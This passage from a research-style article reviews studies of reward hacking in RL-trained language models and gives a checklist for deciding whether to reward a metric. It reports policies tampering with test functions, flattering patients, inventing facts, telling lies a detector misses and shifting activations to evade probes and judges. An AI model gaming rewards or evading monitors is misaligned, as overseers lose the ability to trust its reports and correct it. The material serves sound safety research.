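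The researchers first used two simple monitors. One was a probe on the policy's activations, trained on deceptive answers from unrelated datasets. The other was a language-model judge, Qwen3 235B, whose instructions described reward hacking in general but not the loophole. In the coding environment, the researchers subtracted 3.0 from the reward for each flagged rollout, the same amount they gave for a correct answer.

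In all ten coding runs without a monitor, the policy hacked the reward. With a penalty from either the judge or the probe, it still did so in most runs. Once the loophole was closed, policies trained against the judge solved 12.7% of unseen problems, barely more than the untrained model, and those trained against the probe solved slightly fewer than that model.

### Why accuracy before training was a poor guide

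On saved rollouts, the Qwen judge was right 85.7% of the time and another judge, GLM 5.1, 85.2%. Both caught about 67% of hacks. But policies trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of problems, while those trained against the Qwen judge solved 12.7%. Among the four judges Wong and colleagues tried, the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during training. Four judges are too few to establish a rule, and letting the judge reason before its verdict helped the Qwen judge but made GLM 5.1 worse.

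The experiments also used simulated monitors, made by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking and preserved coding performance at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy.

The 90% monitor worked because it gave honest attempts a higher expected reward than hacks. A successful hack earns 3.5 but loses 3.0 nine times out of ten, so its expected reward is 3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8. Around the time hacking took off, an honest attempt solved the problem about 35% of the time. With false alarms on 10% of honest attempts, its expected reward is 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25.

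The same arithmetic gives a general condition. Write $s$ for the success rate of honest attempts, $r$ for the monitor's recall, $f$ for its false positive rate and $w$ for the penalty as a multiple of the reward for a correct answer. Honest attempts earn more than hacks if

$$w(r - f) > 1 - s$$

With $s$ = 0.35 and $w$ = 1, recall minus the false positive rate has to exceed 0.65. In the coding environment, the monitors started out like this:

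| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Qwen judge | 67% | 3.5% | 0.64 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 0.41 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 0.40 |

Only the first meets the threshold. The probe was too weak at this penalty even before the policy adapted to it. The judge was so close to the threshold that a small loss of recall would have determined the result. Hacking also still scores higher under the 70% monitor, at 1.4 against 0.65, so doing no worse than the real monitors is only weak evidence in that monitor's favour.

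Another advantage of random errors is that the monitor misses the same share of every kind of hack. A real judge misses some kinds much more often than others, and training makes those kinds more common, so the judge's recall falls.

The invented coding assistant would have the same problem. Suppose tampering with tests always earned the full reward of 1, and the developers subtracted 1 for every flag. With honest success at 53.6%, honest work would earn more on average only if the tampering detector's recall exceeded its false positive rate by more than 0.46. That difference starts at 0.85, but if recall halved to 45%, it would fall to 0.40 and tampering would earn more.

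### Easier problems

The condition also suggests that monitors should work better on easier problems, where honest attempts succeed more often. Wong and colleagues compared three equally large training sets, on which the untrained model's average success rate was 20%, 38% and 49%. Hacking was less common on the easier sets, both with and without monitors. Without monitors, 100% of runs hacked on the hardest set and 60% on the easiest.

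Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easiest set, and final performance was about 4 percentage points higher. The researchers continued those runs from 400 to 800 steps to check whether the easier problems had only delayed the hacking, and the hacking rates hardly changed.

The expected rewards can't explain the unmonitored result, because a hack without a penalty always earns at least as much as an honest attempt. Comparing rewards within each group probably matters. If one rollout in a group of 16 hacks and the other 15 fail, the hack gets an advantage of about +3.9. If eight of the others are correct, the hack gets only about +0.9 and each correct answer gets the same advantage, so a rare hack is less likely to become common.

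### Stronger penalties

Wong and colleagues varied the strength of the monitor's signal by changing the size of the penalty, the threshold for flagging, and whether the penalty was all-or-nothing or grew with the monitor's score. They measured strength as the average penalty relative to the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps. The model hacked less when the signal was stronger (a correlation of −0.65). When penalties were small or infrequent, the model learned to hack despite them.

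But stronger signals also encouraged evasion. In the strongest setting, the penalty grew with the probe's score and had twice the weight of a correct answer. In 40% of those runs, the model degenerated into giving almost only wrong answers that the probe didn't flag. The average penalty was close to the whole reward for solving the problem, so correctness contributed little to the update. When every answer in a group is wrong, the one with the lowest probe score gets the highest advantage, even if it doesn't try to solve the problem. Degeneration was rare overall, occurring in 12 of 670 runs.

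A policy can evade a probe by writing answers that the probe would have misread even before training, or its activations can change so that the probe gives the same text a lower score. To isolate the effect of the changed activations, the researchers ran the same answers through the trained and untrained models and compared the probe's scores, which range from 0 to 1. After training with the basic penalty, the scores were 0.24 lower on average. Evasion through text came first, and the activations shifted only once hacking was already common.

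This result is relevant to Nanda's dispute with Schoen about whether other probes would still work after one had failed. The shift was largest at layer 22, which the probe monitored, and smaller at layer 18. Probes at layers 9, 27 and 35 showed no such fall in score. This somewhat supports Nanda's view, although the experiment used only one small model and a fixed probe.

### Screening, and probes trained on the same hacks

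Screening with a probe eliminated the shift in activations, but hacking could still emerge through answers that the probe misclassified. Screening with a judge brought no benefit.

When Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to screen out every true hack, the model still hacked in four runs in ten. They counted a rollout as a hack only if its solution was wrong, so the screen kept rollouts that replaced the test function but also solved the problem. These earned full reward, which made replacing the function more common. A filter therefore has to cover the behaviour that leads to the hack as well as the hack itself.

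In a preliminary 2025 benchmark with three runs per design, the same researchers found that penalties worked somewhat better than screening. When they used a probe trained on hacks from the coding task itself as a penalty, it prevented hacking in every run. In the 2026 study, such a probe again suppressed hacking. When the researchers repeated the runs that had supplied its training examples, the activations didn't shift. In runs with new seeds, hacking stayed suppressed but the probe's score fell by 0.32, more than with the weaker probe, and a developer tracking only the hacking rate would have missed the drop.

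In one run, the researchers set a probe's threshold so low that it flagged about 60% of rollouts at the start. The policy never took up hacking, so nearly all the flags were false alarms, and over 400 steps they fell almost to zero. But the probe's recall on saved hacks, measured with the trained model's activations, also fell, from 89% to 48%. If hacking had begun later, the probe would have missed about half of it, even though the drop in flags would have looked on a dashboard like improving accuracy.

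### Judges that were never trained against

The strongest evidence for Schoen's worry comes from the judges. In the first three runs against the Qwen judge, its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. Wong and colleagues then gave the same rollouts to three judges that had played no part in training:

| Judge | Fall in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B (used in training) | 43 points | |
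| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34 points | 19 to 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33 points | 14 to 51 |
| GLM 5.1 | 30 points | 12 to 48 |

Evasion may not explain all of this fall in accuracy. Judges miss hacks more often than they wrongly flag honest work, so their accuracy drops when hacks make up more of the rollouts. If the error rates had stayed the same as on the saved rollouts and every new rollout were a hack, accuracy would have fallen by about 18 points for the Qwen judge and GLM 5.1, and by 5 points or less for DeepSeek and Kimi. The conclusion that evasion carries over is therefore well supported for DeepSeek and Kimi, but less certain for GLM 5.1.

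All four judges used the same instructions, which may have given them the same blind spots. A held-out judge's errors are not independent just because it comes from another company. The coding assistant's developers would learn more from the engineers' verdicts.

### The improved designs in the other two environments

Wong and colleagues applied what they had learned from coding to medical chat and biographies. They lowered the thresholds to catch more hacks and replaced some hard prompts with easier ones. They also switched to a more capable judge and used the probes for screening instead of penalties.

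In medical chat, the basic probe had no effect. The improved probe design cut the rate of wrongly agreeing with patients by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, but lowered performance by 1.2 points. The improved judge cut the rate by 23.2 points without lowering performance.

At its original threshold, the medical probe caught 18% of hacks and flagged 10% of innocent answers. At the new threshold, it caught 75% and flagged 48%. Its accuracy was almost the same at both, 62% and 61%, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have had no reason to prefer the threshold that worked.

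For biographies, the improved judge cut hacking by 86.2 points and suppressed it fully, but the improved probe cut it by only 9 points. The probe caught 68% of hacks in its test data but only about 30% of those that appeared while hacking was rising rapidly. Easier prompts and screening, which had helped elsewhere, made the biography probe slightly less effective.

| Average score | Untrained | Trained without loophole | No monitor | Improved judge | Improved probe |
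|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of facts | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Share of facts that are true | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Writing quality | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.37 |

The study's overall performance score for biographies is roughly the sum of these three rows. It is 1.46 without a monitor and 1.25 with the improved judge, so the model that invents facts scores higher. As with the legal experiment's combined correctness score, the problem is visible only in the separate components.

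### Lie detectors in preference training

A detector can also influence training without applying a penalty. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) used a lie detector to help label the training data. The experiments mainly trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used about 65,000 pairs of answers, each with one truthful answer and one contradicted by information in the prompt. The detector was a simple probe trained on 5% of the data.

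Simulated labellers valued a truthful answer at 1, a lie the detector missed at 2 and a lie it caught at −1. A policy that could avoid detection therefore scored highest by lying. The researchers trained a reward model on the resulting preferences, then used GRPO to train the policy against it.

If the detector missed lies at random, a lie would earn $2(1-r) - r = 2 - 3r$ on average, where $r$ is the detector's recall. That is less than the truth earns whenever recall exceeds one third. But the policies lied in over 85% of their answers when recall was below roughly 70 to 75%, evidently because they had learned to tell the kinds of lies that the detector missed. One policy trained with a detector with 95% recall lied in 8% of its answers, while another trained with a detector with 57% recall lied in 93%.

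Cundy and Gleave found that high lie-detector recall, preferably above 90%, favoured honesty, as did a strong KL penalty that kept the policy close to an honest reference model. With recall around 68%, a large enough penalty brought lying close to zero, whereas with a weak penalty about 90% of answers were undetected lies.

The third condition was less exploration. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on fixed pairs of answers, so the lie detector never checks the policy's own answers during training. Lying stayed below 25% at realistic levels of recall. But the policy still learned something from labels that favoured undetected lies, and it lied more as recall fell.

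The KL result may be hard to use in practice. The default KL coefficient in these experiments was 0.1, while Wong and colleagues used 0.001. The two aren't strictly comparable because the rewards differ, but Cundy and Gleave note that modern training of reasoning models uses smaller and smaller values. Cundy and Gleave found that a more powerful reward model generally led to more lying, which is a bad sign for larger systems that may learn what a detector misses from fewer examples.

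Many of the dishonest policies' answers scored just below the detector's threshold but well above typical honest answers. A developer who logged the scores as well as the flags could have noticed the change in scores.

### Probe features as a reward for correcting mistakes

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reward a good behaviour instead of penalising a bad one. They wanted Gemma-3-12B-IT to invent fewer facts in long answers. One pair of probes finds factual claims and estimates which are false. The model then decides separately whether to keep, retract or correct each suspect claim. A second pair of probes scores the retraction or correction, and the reward is that score multiplied by ratings of legibility and relevance.

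The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. That figure includes the probes running alongside the trained model and a choice of the best of 32 candidate corrections for each claim. The parts contributed as follows:

- 10 points came from the policy itself making fewer false claims
- 35 points came from inserting corrections into the answer, which made the text that followed more accurate
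- 13 points came from the corrections fixing the claims they addressed

The original model, with the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, already achieved a reduction of about 31%, so much of the gain comes from using probes while the model answers. The headline figure therefore overstates the evidence that a probe makes a good reward. The probes were, however, about 90 times cheaper per rewarded correction than the web-searching grader whose labels had trained them.

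The design also limits evasion. During training, the reward probes used activations from a frozen copy of the original model, so changes in the policy's own activations couldn't affect the score. A policy could still evade the probes by changing its wording. Cundy and Gleave also used the original model's activations, and their policies found wording that the detector missed.

### Checklists that reward the wrong things

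In all these experiments, the researchers knew which behaviour they wanted to remove. A rubric, or checklist, is instead meant to cover the overall quality of an answer. The reward is the weighted share of its criteria that a grader marks as met. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with two graders. The weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with their reference panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on about 92% of both.

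Every 25 steps, a share was calculated of the criteria newly credited by the grader that all three reference judges rejected. With the weaker grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in medicine with the weaker grader.

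Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, although the weaker one made about seven times as many. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that rubric grading itself is the cause. But both graders are OpenAI models, so the cause may instead be weaknesses they share.

A stronger grader didn't solve the other problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had their three reference judges compare the medical model before and after training with that grader. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the checklist, but the same judges preferred the base model on 78.4% without it, so a difference between judges can't explain the reversal.

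On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality. A likely reason is that adding material was the easiest way to score well on the checklists, which gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and each configuration had only one training run.

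Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a diagnostic that needs no outside judge. They showed the policy the checklist, sampled answers, and calculated how much less likely the policy was to write those answers without it. This gap narrows as the policy learns the checklist. It tracked the reference panel's scores with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and reached its best value within 100 steps of when the scores reached theirs. The reward from the weaker grader kept rising long after that, so the gap would have been a better guide to when to stop training. But the gap measures progress towards the checklist, so it can't be used to tell whether the checklist is incomplete.

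In later work, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trains on a random subset of the criteria at each step and measures how far the training judge overrates the policy compared with a stronger judge. Varying the criteria makes any one of them harder to exploit, but if none of them penalises false claims, no subset will either. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty checklists before training, which addresses the problem closer to its cause. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives judges known biases so that researchers can identify when hacking begins.

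### What separated the successes from the failures

The clearest difference between these experiments is whether the policy could find and exploit the detector's errors. GRPO makes this easier because it samples many answers and reinforces those the detector misses. Policies trained with GRPO learned to evade lie detectors with 57% recall but mostly failed to evade those with 95%. When a detector's errors were random, there was no pattern for the policy to learn. Policies trained with DPO had no opportunity to search for errors.

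The results also depended on whether the model could get reward through honest work. Easier coding problems reduced hacking even without a monitor, and in the medical setting a correct answer still received twice as much reward as a sycophantic one. When the model could rarely solve the task, penalizing hacking left it little other reward to gain, and in the strongest coding setting it ended up giving answers that did no more than avoid being flagged.

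The rubric study needs a different explanation. A more accurate grader reduced one kind of failure but left the other, because the reward omitted much of what made an answer good. Before spending money on a better detector, developers therefore need to know whether the current one is missing cases or accurately measuring the wrong thing.

The main experiment turned off written reasoning, so these experiments provide little evidence about monitors that read a chain of thought. They also mostly used models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Cundy and Gleave mention that larger models may be easier to probe but also better at exploiting gaps in the measure. Their comparison of model sizes showed no clear trend.

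Knowing the loophole also gave the researchers an advantage that developers usually lack. Wong and colleagues could label every coding rollout, count the hacks exactly and see when a monitor had stopped working. For medical chat and biographies, they chose the probes' thresholds using labelled examples from the same task. In production there may be several loopholes, and a monitor that suppresses one could leave the policy to learn another that nobody is counting. The biography probe's recall fell from 68% in testing to about 30% in training even though the researchers had defined the hack in advance, so the coding assistant's developers shouldn't expect their detector to do better on a hack they haven't thought of.

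## Deciding whether to promote a metric

In the experiments with monitors, a detector's accuracy on saved rollouts poorly predicted how well it worked in the reward. Developers therefore need more than a good correlation in the log before promoting a metric. The seven questions below are ordered roughly from least work to most, and most candidates should fail one of the early ones. The order is based on judgement, and nobody has tested the list as a whole.

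| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the existing reward already move the behaviour the right way? | Keep logging it | Continue |
| 2. Can a change to the task, data or grader remove the cause of the problem? | Make the change and use the metric to check it | Continue |
| 3. Is the metric part of the goal, or a cause of it? | Continue, but confirm a supposed cause with test 1 | It is only a sign, so log it unless the easiest way to raise it also serves the goal |
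| 4. Is there a cheap way to raise it without serving the goal? | Close the loophole or don't promote | Continue, but look harder with test 3 |
| 5. Are its errors patterned? | Improve the metric first | Continue, since random errors mostly slow training down |
| 6. Will an independent held-out metric remain? | Continue | Don't promote |
| 7. Would gaming be visible and reversible? | Run a short trial (test 4) | Keep it as a diagnostic |

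To find out whether training already increases a behaviour, developers need a run in which its metric has zero weight. If test-running climbs from 40% of rollouts to 70% in such a run, a bonus would add little except a way to cheat. If it stays at 40%, the gap in success rates between rollouts that run tests and those that don't may come from differences between tasks, which GRPO ignores because it compares rollouts of the same task.

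Fixing a cause often takes less work than training against its effects. Developers can restore the original test files before scoring, correct a faulty task, or replace problems that the assistant almost never solves. The metric then stays out of the reward, and developers can use it to check whether the fix worked.

A metric is part of the goal if developers would want the behaviour it measures even if nothing else changed. For example, they would want the assistant to leave a user's files alone even if every test passed either way. Nobody wants test runs for their own sake, so running tests is at best a cause of good code.

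To answer the fifth question, developers can sort a detector's mistakes by kind of tampering and check whether they cluster, as the real judges' mistakes did in the earlier experiments.

If no independent metric would remain, the developers should not promote the candidate, however good it is. The last question is how bad a mistake would be, which depends on whether the developers would notice it and could undo it. An engineer who reads rollouts will soon notice empty tests, but a bonus for sounding careful might produce rollouts that simply look better than before. Going back to an earlier checkpoint doesn't recall a released model or remove data that the policy has already written for training the next one.

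### Test 1: force the behaviour

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) describes a software company that screens job applicants partly by their open-source contributions. Contributing might make people better engineers, or people who are already good engineers might contribute more. Applicants who learn about the screening will contribute more in either case, but the company gets better engineers only if contributing improves their skills.

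They call the response *improvement* if it raises the applicants' true quality, and *gaming* if it changes only the company's prediction. The improvement from a decision rule $f$ is

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[Y \text{ after people respond to } f] - \mathbb{E}[Y]$$

where $Y$ is true quality. Miller and colleagues prove that a general method for designing rules with positive $I(f)$ could also be used to work out which variables cause which. Choosing good incentives is therefore at least as hard as causal inference. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) takes this to mean that designers must make some assumptions about the causal structure. The coding assistant's developers have an easier option than the employer, because they can force the behaviour and see what happens.

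In the forced version, the software runs the visible tests in every rollout just before the assistant would answer, shows it the output and lets it continue. A control group attempts the same tasks as usual. Suppose the results are:

| | Success rate | Gain over the log's average |
|---|---|---|
| All logged rollouts | 53.6% | |
| Logged rollouts in which the assistant chose to run the tests | 62% | 8.4 points |
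| Tests forced in every rollout | 55% | 1.4 points |

Requiring every rollout to run the tests achieves only a sixth of the gain that the log suggested. Assuming this doesn't affect the 40% of rollouts that would have run the tests anyway, success in the other 60% rises from 48% to 50.3%. The causal effect is then about 2.3 points, compared with a gap of 14 points in the log, so most of the gap was due to selection.

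With 1,000 rollouts in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 4.4 points. That is small enough to reject a gain of 8.4 points, but too large to show that the 1.4-point gain is real. Shrinking the margin to 1.4 points would take nearly 10,000 rollouts per group, though comparing results task by task should reduce that number. The smaller experiment is sufficient here because the argument for a bonus depended on the gain being 8.4 points.

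Running tests may still be useful if forcing them to run produces only a small gain, because the assistant may not yet know how to use the output and could learn to during training. A large gain doesn't prove that a bonus for running tests would work, since the assistant could earn the bonus without acting on the results. If forcing helps, the developers can keep having the software run the tests every time, and the hidden-test reward gives the assistant a reason to use the output.

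Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, did something similar with real coding agents and 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Their baseline counts for DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner imply that it solved 63% of the issues for which it wrote a test file and 40% of the others. When they told the model not to write test files, the share of issues for which it wrote one fell from 88% to about 15%. Its success rate fell by 1.8 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 5.8 to a rise of 2.2. It would have fallen by about 17 points if the test files had caused the whole gap between 63% and 40%.

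Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2, which rarely wrote test files, to write them. It did so on another 93% of issues and used 20% more output tokens, but solved 359 issues both before and after, gaining 27 and losing 27 others. None of the four models they studied showed a statistically significant change in issues solved. The agents could still run existing tests or check their code in other ways, so this evidence applies only to writing test files. Each condition also had only one run per issue, and the intervals don't rule out losses large enough to matter.

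### When improving a marker does harm

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs could suppress the extra beats, so the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing them saved lives. The investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 (75%) of them, and the investigators then randomly assigned those patients to an active drug or a placebo.

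*Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on these drugs had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The risk of death was 2.5 times as high, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 4.5. The treatment was supposed to prevent non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia, but there were 33 of these events on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

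The extra beats predicted death and the drugs suppressed them, but the drugs also caused harm that the marker didn't capture, even though nobody was gaming the measurement. The investigators discovered this because they had a control group and counted deaths. For the same reason, a forced-behaviour test has to measure the goal as directly as possible. If the developers only checked that forced test runs produced more passing visible tests, they would repeat the mistake of judging the drugs by the heartbeats.

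The trial shows that a good marker can fail badly, but not how often markers fail. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, even doctors have applied the result too broadly, to kinds of heart disease that the trial didn't study.

### When a sign can still be a good reward

The third question allows an exception for some signs, and Miller and colleagues give an example. A feature $X$ raises quality $Y$, which raises a visible sign $Z$. The decision rule uses only $Z$, and raising $Z$ directly does nothing for quality. People choose how much to change $X$ and $Z$, at a cost that includes a term $C_{12}$ linking the two changes. In their model, quality improves by exactly $-C_{12}$. If $C_{12}$ is negative, raising both together costs less than raising them separately, so people who want a higher $Z$ also raise $X$, which improves quality.

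Whether a metric is safe to reward depends on the easiest way to score well on it. Passing hidden tests doesn't make code good, but because the assistant can't see them, the easiest way to pass is usually to write code that works. Visible tests would make a worse reward, since the assistant could write code that handles only the inputs in those tests.

### Test 2: select by the metric

Best-of-$n$ selection can test how a metric holds up under optimization without any training. The developers sample $n$ attempts at each task, keep the one that scores highest on the metric, and have independent judges score it without seeing the metric. They repeat this as $n$ doubles from 1 to perhaps 64. If the judges' scores level off or fall while the metric keeps rising, the metric is unreliable at the top of its range.

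The formula in Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, shows why this test finds problems that an average hides. Let $u$ be a rollout's rank on the metric among attempts at the same task, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality at that rank. The expected quality of the winner is

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

As $n$ grows, the weight $n u^{n-1}$ concentrates near $u = 1$. At $n = 64$, nearly half of the winners come from the top 1% of rollouts, but those rollouts barely affect a correlation calculated over the whole log. Gui and colleagues also prove that $V(n)$ can't change direction more often than $Q(u)$ does.

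In one experiment, a reward model chose among $n$ answers, up to 256, to each of 500 mathematics problems. When it could see the questions, accuracy was highest at $n = 64$, with no statistically clear fall afterwards. When it saw only the answers, accuracy was highest at $n = 4$ and had fallen by 6 percentage points at $n = 256$. On public data with 32 responses per prompt, clear failures of this kind were rare and all occurred in code generation, but 32 responses are too few to rule out a decline at larger $n$.

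GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so the metric has to rank those attempts well. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. The overall correlation came mostly from agreement about which prompts had good answers in general. Choosing answers by GPT-5's scores gave just 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have given.

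GPT-5 gave equal scores to both answers in 67% of the pairs, which made things worse. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, Landesberg asked GPT-5 directly which was better, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. Ties also matter in training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures both the share of tied pairs and the share of groups in which every reward is the same. If six of eight answers score 0.8 and the others score 0.6 and 0, 54% of the pairs are tied, but GRPO can still learn from the group because the rewards differ.

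Public benchmarks can help the company choose a ready-made reward model. Average scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025) correlated at 0.87 with best-of-$n$ performance. But that correlation doesn't show how well a particular reward model ranks attempts at the company's own tasks.

Passing test 2 isn't enough to justify promotion, because selection can favour behaviour that merely accompanies success as easily as behaviour that causes it. Suppose every task had the success rates in the log, and the developers kept one of eight rollouts, preferring those that ran tests. About 61.8% of the selected rollouts would succeed, a gain of 8.2 points. Forcing rollouts to run tests gains only 1.4 points, so the metric would fail test 1 despite passing test 2.

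When developers run the best-of-$n$ test on a metric, they should track their other diagnostics in the winning answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that best-of-$n$ makes an unwanted behaviour more common when that behaviour is over-represented among the highest-scoring answers. For example, if the winners edit test files more often as $n$ grows, the metric favours tampering even if it was meant to measure something else. The test can't be used to choose a weight for the metric, because it uses only the order of the scores, whereas GRPO uses their sizes.

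### Test 3: try to cheat the metric

The developers can also tell the assistant how the metric works, instruct it to score as high as possible, and read what it does on perhaps 50 tasks. If asked to maximise credit for test runs, it might write an empty test or run a passing test repeatedly. If the engineers accept less of this work than usual while the metric rises, the answer to question 4 is yes. Not seeing this pattern is weaker evidence for a no, because the assistant may refuse to cheat or may not think of a trick it would discover during training.

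Not every trick is equally likely to spread. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied language-model judges that sometimes accepted nonsense as a correct answer to a mathematics problem, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For each pattern they calculated its *exposure*, the number of times per training step that the policy would get credit for it:

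$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot p \cdot f$$

Here $N$ is the number of rollouts per step, $p$ is how often the starting policy produces the pattern, and $f$ is how often the judge accepts it.

Suppose the coding assistant's developers use 256 rollouts per step and find two tricks. Printing fake test output appears in 2% of ordinary rollouts, and the metric credits it half the time, so its exposure is 2.56 credited rollouts per step. Writing an empty test appears in 0.1%, and the metric always credits it, so its exposure is 0.256. The assistant will probably learn to print fake output first, even though the metric credits the empty test more reliably.

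Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation in 12 of their 36 main training runs. The first pattern the model exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6 and the highest frequency in only 2. Exploitation occurred only on problems that the untrained model rarely solved, which agrees with Wong and colleagues' finding about easier problems.

The result comes from a policy with 1.5 billion parameters and from 14 known patterns. Only 19 of 174,760 ordinary responses contained any of these patterns, so the researchers had to fine-tune the policy to produce them more often. In most of the main runs, about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples contained one of these patterns. Later runs with only 3 to 3.8% gave the same result, with all six predictions correct. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted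 more often later replaced it.

Blocking the most exposed trick may not help for long. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited in an earlier run. Use of a different pattern then rose sharply, only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other. Developers should therefore repeat the test after each fix.

### Published stress tests for graders

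If a program computes the metric, developers can test it before training without using a model. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, generated many kinds of wrong answers and ran them through deliberately faulty graders and stricter versions of them. The faulty code grader accepted 56% of the wrong programs. In a step-by-step repair, refusing credit for printed text cut the rate from 55% to 26%, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero. These rates depend on which wrong answers Ray chose to generate, so they don't predict how often a policy would find the faults. The useful cases are those that one grader accepts and the other rejects, because each points to a specific repair.

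A stricter grader can also recognise fewer valid formats. Ray replayed 100 mathematics cases through two checkers built on open-source software. The looser one could read 90 and wrongly accepted 10. The stricter one wrongly accepted none but could read only 76. It didn't reject any correct answers in this small set, but it might on real tasks, and the policy would then lose reward for correct answers.

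*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) is an open-source library that generates reliability tests for language-model judges and lets people accept, reject or edit the tests before running them. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) alters the judge's rubric instead of the answers. Both approaches help in deciding whether to promote a judge's score, because if the judge changes its verdict when someone rewords an answer or a criterion without changing its meaning, the policy being trained can exploit the wording.

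To test a judge, developers can alter known cases of tampering by adding features found in earlier hacks. When Wong and colleagues trained against a judge, the share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Each feature correlated only very weakly with the judge's errors, so neither accounts for much of the error by itself. But developers can easily add such an explanation to the known cases and see whether the judge becomes more lenient.

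### Test 4: run a short trial

A metric that passes the first three tests is ready for a short training run with a small weight. The developers should train several copies with different random seeds, and pair each with a control run that has the same seed but no bonus. Before training starts, they should write down what would make them stop. Otherwise, once the rewarded metric is rising, they may excuse a fall in other metrics.

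For the coding assistant, the rules might be:

- stop a run if its hidden-test pass rate is 5 points below its control at two checks in a row
- stop the trial if the engineers accept 10 points less of the work than in the controls
- stop if engineers find a new way of earning the bonus without doing useful work in more than 2% of the rollouts they read
- promote the metric only if the engineers accept more of the work at the end

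The limits for stopping a trial have to be wider than the noise. If each check uses 1,000 rollouts per run, chance will put the hidden-test rate 5 points below the control about 1% of the time, so two such checks in a row would be convincing evidence of a real drop. Engineers' verdicts are scarcer, so a 5-point limit on acceptance would often stop a harmless trial. With five seeds and 100 verdicts per run, the 95% margin on the difference in acceptance is about 6 points, before allowing for differences between seeds.

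The number of seeds limits what a clean result can show. If a bonus would lead to hacking in 40% of runs, three seeds would all be clean 22% of the time. Five clean runs are still compatible with a true hacking rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence, and ten clean runs with a rate of up to 26%.

A trial can also be too short. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, a pattern appeared in between 234 and 804 rewarded responses before its frequency rose sharply. At an exposure of 2 per step, reaching 500 would take 250 steps, or fewer if the pattern became more common during the trial. A 50-step trial would probably end before the sharp rise. The developers can use the exposures from test 3 to choose a length, although the numbers could be quite different for a larger policy.

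The final checkpoints need a grader that played no part in training. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, the training judge is either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B, and a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, only grades the trained policies. This is sensible, though the two GPT-OSS models come from the same family and may miss the same problems. The coding assistant's developers can have the engineers grade the final checkpoints.

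The limits of 5 points, 10 points and 2%, the five seeds, the 50 tasks and the largest $n$ of 64 are all judgements, not values established by experiment. A company whose assistant can delete customers' data should choose stricter values. The margins and the confidence limits on failure rates are standard statistics, valid if the runs and rollouts are independent. It is also not established how large a forced gain must be for a behaviour to deserve a bonus. Dropping the bonus for test runs reflects a judgement that a gain of only 1.4 points is too small to justify a new loophole.

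### Verdicts on the four logged behaviours

| Behaviour | Relation to the goal | Cheapest empty way to satisfy a reward | Alternative to a reward | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
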